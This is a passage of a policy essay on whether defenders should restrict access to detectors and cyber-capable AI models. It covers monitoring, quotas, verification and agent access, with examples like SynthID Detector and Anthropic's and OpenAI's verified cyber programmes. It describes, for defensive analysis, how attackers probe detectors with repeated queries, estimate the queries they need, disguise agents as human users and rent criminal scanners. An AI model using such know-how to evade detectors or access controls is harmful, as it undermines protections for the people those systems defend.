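Monitoring text seems to require storing more than fingerprints. Brown and colleagues' system keeps suspicious conversations because its reviewing model has to read earlier ones from other accounts to judge whether they form part of one attack. Some of these will be legitimate conversations about sensitive subjects, and a customer may not expect a model to reread them because a stranger sent a similar request.

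A monitor that compares content across all users doesn't need to identify them. MalProtect, for example, doesn't distinguish between accounts. Monitors that track individual accounts can store less content, but they rely more on linking accounts that belong to the same person, and the data used for this can reveal who customers are, including honest ones. Anthropic used request metadata to trace some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

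Anthropic also shares technical indicators from these cases with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. This should help them recognise the same attacker on another service, but sharing could also spread mistakes. If a company shared every flag in the first base-rate example, 93% of the accounts it reported would belong to honest customers, who might then have trouble with other services without knowing why.

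Deleting records quickly protects customers but limits which scans a monitor can connect. The retail hackers made their four scans over two weeks. A service that deleted its records every day or two would probably have lost the evidence of one scan before the next arrived. To connect all four, it would have needed to keep some record of every customer's files for at least two weeks.

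## Should defenders restrict automated access?

Monitoring can detect misuse only after queries arrive, so an attacker who needs four verdicts may finish testing before any pattern appears. Access restrictions let defenders decide in advance who may query a service and how much they can learn from it. But small companies, researchers and defenders' own AI agents use the same services, so any restriction affects them too.

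### Four levels of access

A defender can let anyone query a detector, let nobody outside the company do so, or choose something in between.

| Access | What an attacker loses | Cost to small organisations | Cost to researchers | Cost to defenders' AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, with quotas | Large numbers of queries per account | Little, unless they have a lot to check | Large audits take weeks or cost money | They stop when the quota runs out |
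| Open, with vague or delayed answers | Scores for ranking drafts, or quick rounds of testing | They can't set their own thresholds | They can't study near misses | Answers may come too late to act on |
| Verified users only | Anonymity and cheap extra accounts | Paperwork, waiting and possible refusal | The provider can choose its critics | They need an approved person or organisation behind them |
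| No outside access | Direct queries | They get no service | They can't test the detector | They have nothing to query |

Quotas are the mildest restriction, but they favour customers who can pay. VirusTotal guarantees the availability of its data only to premium customers. If a charity's agent screens files through the free API, it has to wait or work without verdicts after 500 requests in a day.

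The value of a delay depends on whether the attacker can still connect the answer to the item. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) ranks a defender's responses to AI-generated media by how much they reveal. Removing or labelling a post immediately gives the strongest signal. Acting on the post later gives a weaker one, and acting against the account without identifying the post is weaker still. Using the detector only to compile totals gives no signal. But an honest agent deciding whether to open a file needs the strongest signal, because it needs an immediate answer about that file.

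Closing an API also doesn't always stop attackers from using a detector as a test oracle. Leibowicz and colleagues class a social network's detector as open to queries if it checks every post and visibly acts on the result, because anyone can post a variation and see whether the network acts on it. The network could keep the detector fully private by using it only for internal statistics, but then couldn't use it to remove harmful posts.

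### When secrecy helps

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) asked when revealing how a defence works makes it stronger. The paper contrasts open-source programmers, who publish their code so that others can find and fix its flaws, with the military, which hides its defences so that enemies can't plan around them. According to the Shostack + Friends blog post *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the two groups disagree because they start from different assumptions. Swire's model rates the relevant factors only as high or low.

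One factor, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. Secrecy helps a lot in surveillance, for instance, because people who don't know anyone is listening learn nothing about the listener. It helps much less against attackers who can try repeatedly, because they learn more about what the defender is hiding with each attempt.

It is possible to put rough numbers on this for a detector. Suppose an attacker needs K bits of information to find an item that passes, learns L bits from an average query, and makes N queries before the defender changes the detector. The attacker has not learned enough as long as

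NL < K.

If the attacker needs 20 bits of information (K = 20) and is 99% sure each time that the draft will fail, each verdict gives about 0.08 bits, so the attacker needs about 250 queries. That is half the daily quota on VirusTotal's public API. If the service instead returned a score that gave 6 bits, four queries could be enough. A real attacker would probably need more, because successive answers repeat some of the same information.

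Quotas and verified accounts lower N, vague answers lower L, and retraining the detector makes some of the attacker's knowledge obsolete. An AI agent mainly raises N, though the information it already has about such detectors may also lower K.

Defenders can also learn from queries, but antivirus companies learn far more from a new file on VirusTotal than a moderation provider does from another hateful message. Open access is easier to justify when the defender learns a lot from each submission.

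This benefit depends on the defender recognising the test. The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) objected to Swire's conclusion that cybersecurity and physical security need not differ, pointing out that people notice if someone steals their chair but may not know that someone has hacked them. Similarly, the industry had the LeakerLocker sample for eight months without recognising what it was.

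Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) argues that the incentive to disclose depends on competitive advantage as well as security. Closing a detector to outsiders makes it harder to attack, but also makes it harder for rivals to copy and helps the company avoid unfavourable audits. Outsiders should therefore not assume that a restriction is necessary just because the company cites security.

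### The detection dilemma

Leibowicz and colleagues describe a dilemma in which making a detector more accessible also makes it easier to circumvent. They developed this argument in workshops with ten people from the media, technology companies and human rights work. They estimate that an attacker with unlimited queries could defeat a 99.9% accurate detector by testing an average of 1,000 variations of the same item.

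This estimate treats each variation as a separate lottery ticket. If each has an independent chance m of passing, the chance that at least one of q variations passes is

1 − (1 − m)^q.

With m = 0.001, the chance is 63% after 1,000 queries, 39% after 500 and 0.4% after four. The hackers who robbed a US retailer after four scans presumably did not rely on random success.

An AI agent may do better than the formula predicts because it can use each answer to choose the next variation. It may do worse if the detector recognises a feature the item needs, because every variation will then fail. Limiting queries therefore protects an erratic detector more than a consistent one, as the earlier experiment on security alerts also suggested.

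Leibowicz and colleagues expected restrictions to work best against unskilled people. Their hypothetical attackers include a teenage bully and a propagandist, who both use easily available tools, and a state intelligence service that can build its own detector or steal access to someone else's. An AI agent could give the bully some of the more capable attackers' skills. That strengthens the argument for limiting queries, since more people could exploit them. But it weakens another protection the paper discusses, publishing a detector's design without its trained parameters. In 2021 only well-resourced groups could be expected to rebuild a detector from its design, and an agent could help others do so.

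Secrecy also can't make up for a poor detector. In a 2020 competition that Facebook funded, the best entry was only about 65% accurate on real users' videos, compared with 50% for guessing, even though nobody had made those videos to get past a detector.

Leibowicz and colleagues recommend a middle course they call "goldilocks exposure". A few trusted organisations would have access to the strongest detectors. Civil society groups would get weaker versions, with rate limits and monitoring, and would vet the journalists and others who wanted to use them. A group that vetted carelessly could lose its access. If a video seemed especially dangerous, a group could send it to someone with a better detector. They warn that people in poorer countries may get little access unless someone funds such groups there.

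### How Google opened SynthID Detector

The paper also recommends that software for making synthetic media should mark its output, because a deliberate signature is much easier to recognise than an accidental flaw. Google's SynthID does this with a watermark that people can't perceive but a matching detector can. Someone who had tried to remove a watermark could use SynthID Detector to check whether the attempt had worked, so Google faced the same decision about access, even though the detector doesn't judge whether a file is harmful.

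In May 2025, Google released SynthID Detector to early testers and invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waitlist (Google's *SynthID Detector*). *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* (Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess, 2025) lists the waitlist among the tool's drawbacks. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the restriction lasted more than a year.

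Google announced on 7 October 2026 that it was launching a separate site to help people identify media made with its own AI or its partners' tools (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says the company expanded access after testing the detector with journalists and media professionals and collecting their feedback. It doesn't mention whether anyone misused the detector during the test, so the decision to expand access doesn't show that the risk of misuse was small.

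Google's *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes keeping detection internal or opening it to trusted partners or the public. It notes that this choice affects what an attacker knows and can access, and therefore which threats matter.

The detector's image results also became less detailed when Google widened access. The 2025 version showed which areas of an image were most likely to carry the watermark. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the public version shows only whether an image has a watermark, though it still identifies the marked segments of video and audio. Whatever Google's reason for the change, a yes or no is much less helpful to someone trying to remove a watermark than a map of where it is.

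Most users can't learn much from a "not detected" result. The image may come from a company that doesn't use SynthID, or heavy editing may have damaged the watermark. An attacker who knows the image was originally marked can learn more from the same result.

The public site requires users to sign in, sets daily limits, and bans bulk checking by software. Google deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a fingerprint of it for 24 hours. The fingerprint could help Google notice someone who submits many versions of a file in one day, but not someone who spreads a few tests over two weeks.

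The ban on bulk checking mainly affects people who follow the rules, such as a newsroom that wants an agent to check every picture it receives. An attacker can ignore the terms of service, and an agent that uses an ordinary web browser may be hard to distinguish from a person. The daily limits are probably more useful. Rijo reports that people make about a million SynthID checks a day, so an attacker's thousand queries would be 0.1% of the traffic.

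### Verified access to cyber-capable models

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried verified access on a larger scale, with AI models that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Both companies needed a way to distinguish defenders from attackers who make the same requests. These models aren't oracles in the sense used here, though, because an attacker wants the models' abilities, not their verdicts.

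OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from someone who wants to fix the code or someone who wants to attack it. Earlier restrictions had made honest work harder because of this ambiguity, so OpenAI decided to consider who was asking as well. In April, it extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI favoured objective and increasingly automated identity checks because it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

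Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to organisations it had chosen. In April 2026, these were launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic). In June, it added about 150 more (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A successful attack on any of these could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not want to release the model generally because it lacked strong enough safeguards against misuse and knew of no other developer that had them.

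Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's approach as more about verifying who uses its models than restricting what the models can do. The two companies' rules have since become more alike, and both now accept applications for different levels of access.

| Level | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and similar work | Identity check and account security; target of two days for a decision |
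| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks to test security | Evidence of expertise; up to 75 users; target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of the most critical systems | Review with the US government; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and similar work | Identity check; individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware security key |
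| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests | Separate approval; some models need a further one |

A small security-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access without formal accreditation, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. It needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. The registration requirement excludes newer firms from this route, however skilled their staff.

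Some of the conditions that Anthropic and OpenAI set for approved customers would suit a defensive service that admits AI agents. An agent usually identifies itself with an API key, and anyone who steals the key can use it. Anthropic requires customers to replace these keys at least every seven days, and will stop allowing them on Defense Access from 15 December 2026. OpenAI bars approved customers from reselling access or passing it on to their own customers, and Anthropic requires separate approval for any service to clients. These rules make it harder for an approved account to become a shared access point like those that distillers of Claude bought from resellers.

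### Complaints from those left out

Anthropic first chose mostly American companies for access to Mythos, and organisations elsewhere worried about having to defend themselves without the same help. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that Indian payment companies, including Razorpay and Pine Labs, wanted to use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems. European banks feared that American firms had better defensive information, according to Payment Expert (2026), and OpenAI wrote to the European Commission and member states offering support.

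In May, Anthropic declined an invitation to a European Parliament hearing on Mythos because of the short notice. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the parliament, called its absence "extremely worrying" (Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*).

Even approved users can lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In June, the US government ordered all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models suspended under export controls. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had never felt what it was like to "face the kill switch". A hospital whose agents relied on a foreign malware detector could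 lose access to it in a similar way.

Individual applicants to OpenAI's trusted cyber access programme must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The programme isn't available in every region, and support staff can't overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it. In one case, OpenAI removed some users' access because of its own technical error and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

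Verification can also be quick. A newsletter by AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. The newsletter suggests that Anthropic looks for public work connected to a specific organisation, which would favour established researchers over newcomers. Infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can apply to OpenAI for subsidised access (OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*).

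### The argument for restricting access

Checking users' identities is one of the few defences that can stop an attacker who needs only a few answers from a service, because the check happens before the service gives any. EDR vendors already apply this reasoning when they try to keep criminals from buying licences.

Critics can reply that determined attackers will get in anyway. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The Next Web concluded that even Anthropic could not fully control who used such a model. The ransomware group Nitrogen obtained genuine EDR licences through careless resellers. Leibowicz and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2021 with a hypothetical spy who uses a journalist's stolen password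 to test a planned disinformation campaign. The company notices the extra traffic and locks the account only after the spy has the result.

These failures show that verification is not enough by itself, but it can still help. An attacker who has to steal an account or create a convincing company has more expenses and more chances to make a mistake. The provider can then close the account and look for others connected with it. Verification is most useful for a detector that has few honest users and whose defeat would cause serious harm, such as PhotoDNA.

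Verification may also be useful for a limited time. Anthropic gave its partners a head start because it expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and people to need the most advanced tools eventually. A detector's developer could likewise restrict access to a new version while checking how easily outsiders could exploit it.

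### Would attackers simply go elsewhere?

Opponents of restriction argue that it mostly burdens people who obey it. Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode told SecurityBrief that "attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". He said this while welcoming Anthropic's verification programme, which had given ArmorCode access, and he wasn't calling for unrestricted models. His point also applies to malware scanners, because an attacker who can't use a public scanner may pay for a criminal one.

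*Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked* (Uren, 2025) describes how criminals rent out access to EDR products, which gets around security companies' efforts to keep out illegitimate buyers. The sellers isolate their test systems so that an EDR product that catches new malware can't send a sample to its vendor. If restrictions push a tester from VirusTotal to such a service, defenders lose a sample they would otherwise have received.

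Whether that leaves defenders worse off depends on how many testers make the move. Let u be the chance that untested malware succeeds, o the chance after testing on an open scanner that shares samples, and c the chance after testing on a private criminal service. Suppose restriction makes a share d of the open scanner's malicious users switch to the criminal service, while the rest attack without testing. If private testing helps, so that c is greater than u, restriction reduces successful attacks only if

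d < (o − u) / (c − u).

If u = 30%, o = 50% and c = 60%, restriction helps as long as fewer than two thirds of the testers switch. If antivirus companies respond faster to uploaded samples and reduce o to 40%, it helps only if fewer than one third switch. If they respond so fast that open testing is no better than not testing, restriction can't help. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of d, but the calculation shows that the best access policy depends on what the defender does with submissions.

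Supporters of restriction can reply that criminal services cost money and carry risks. For example, the police obtained the records of AVCheck's customers. Some people who would casually try a free scanner will not use a criminal service, but the groups that cause the most damage are more likely to. Restriction could therefore reduce the number of testers much more than it reduces losses from attacks.

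Offline copies of a detector are harder to restrict, because quotas and identity checks on an API don't affect them. If the detector is already public, restricting an online version mainly inconveniences people who can't install it themselves. If it is private, the defender can make copies harder to obtain and update the original often. A company can also keep part of its detector on its own servers, so that an isolated copy gives less reliable results, but this also weakens protection for honest customers whose computers have no internet connection.

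### Access for AI agents

Google's SynthID Detector is open to people but not to bulk checks by software, whereas its subsidiary VirusTotal has invited agents to use it since April 2026 and gives each one an identity and a quota. The difference makes some sense, because defenders learn from the files that agents upload to VirusTotal, while Google deletes files from SynthID Detector after the check.

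A complete ban on agents would be a poor choice for most malware scanners. People now use agents to install programs and open files, often faster than a person could check them, so a ban would leave those people less protected. Attackers could still disguise their agents as human users.

A provider could instead decide how much detail an agent gets based on who is responsible for it. Anthropic already does something similar with one model, which it offers as Fable 5.2, with extra safeguards, and as Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use. A defensive service could give any registered agent a limited number of plain verdicts, and give scores and larger quotas to agents whose owners had passed a check. A small company's agent could then ask whether a download was safe without any paperwork, and an auditor could apply for detailed results.

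An attacker could still use the plain verdicts, and four of them might be enough. That risk is probably acceptable for a malware scanner that shares every upload, because the service protects so many honest users. It is harder to accept when the provider learns nothing from the test, as with a detector for images of child abuse. That provider has good reason to check every user before giving any verdict.
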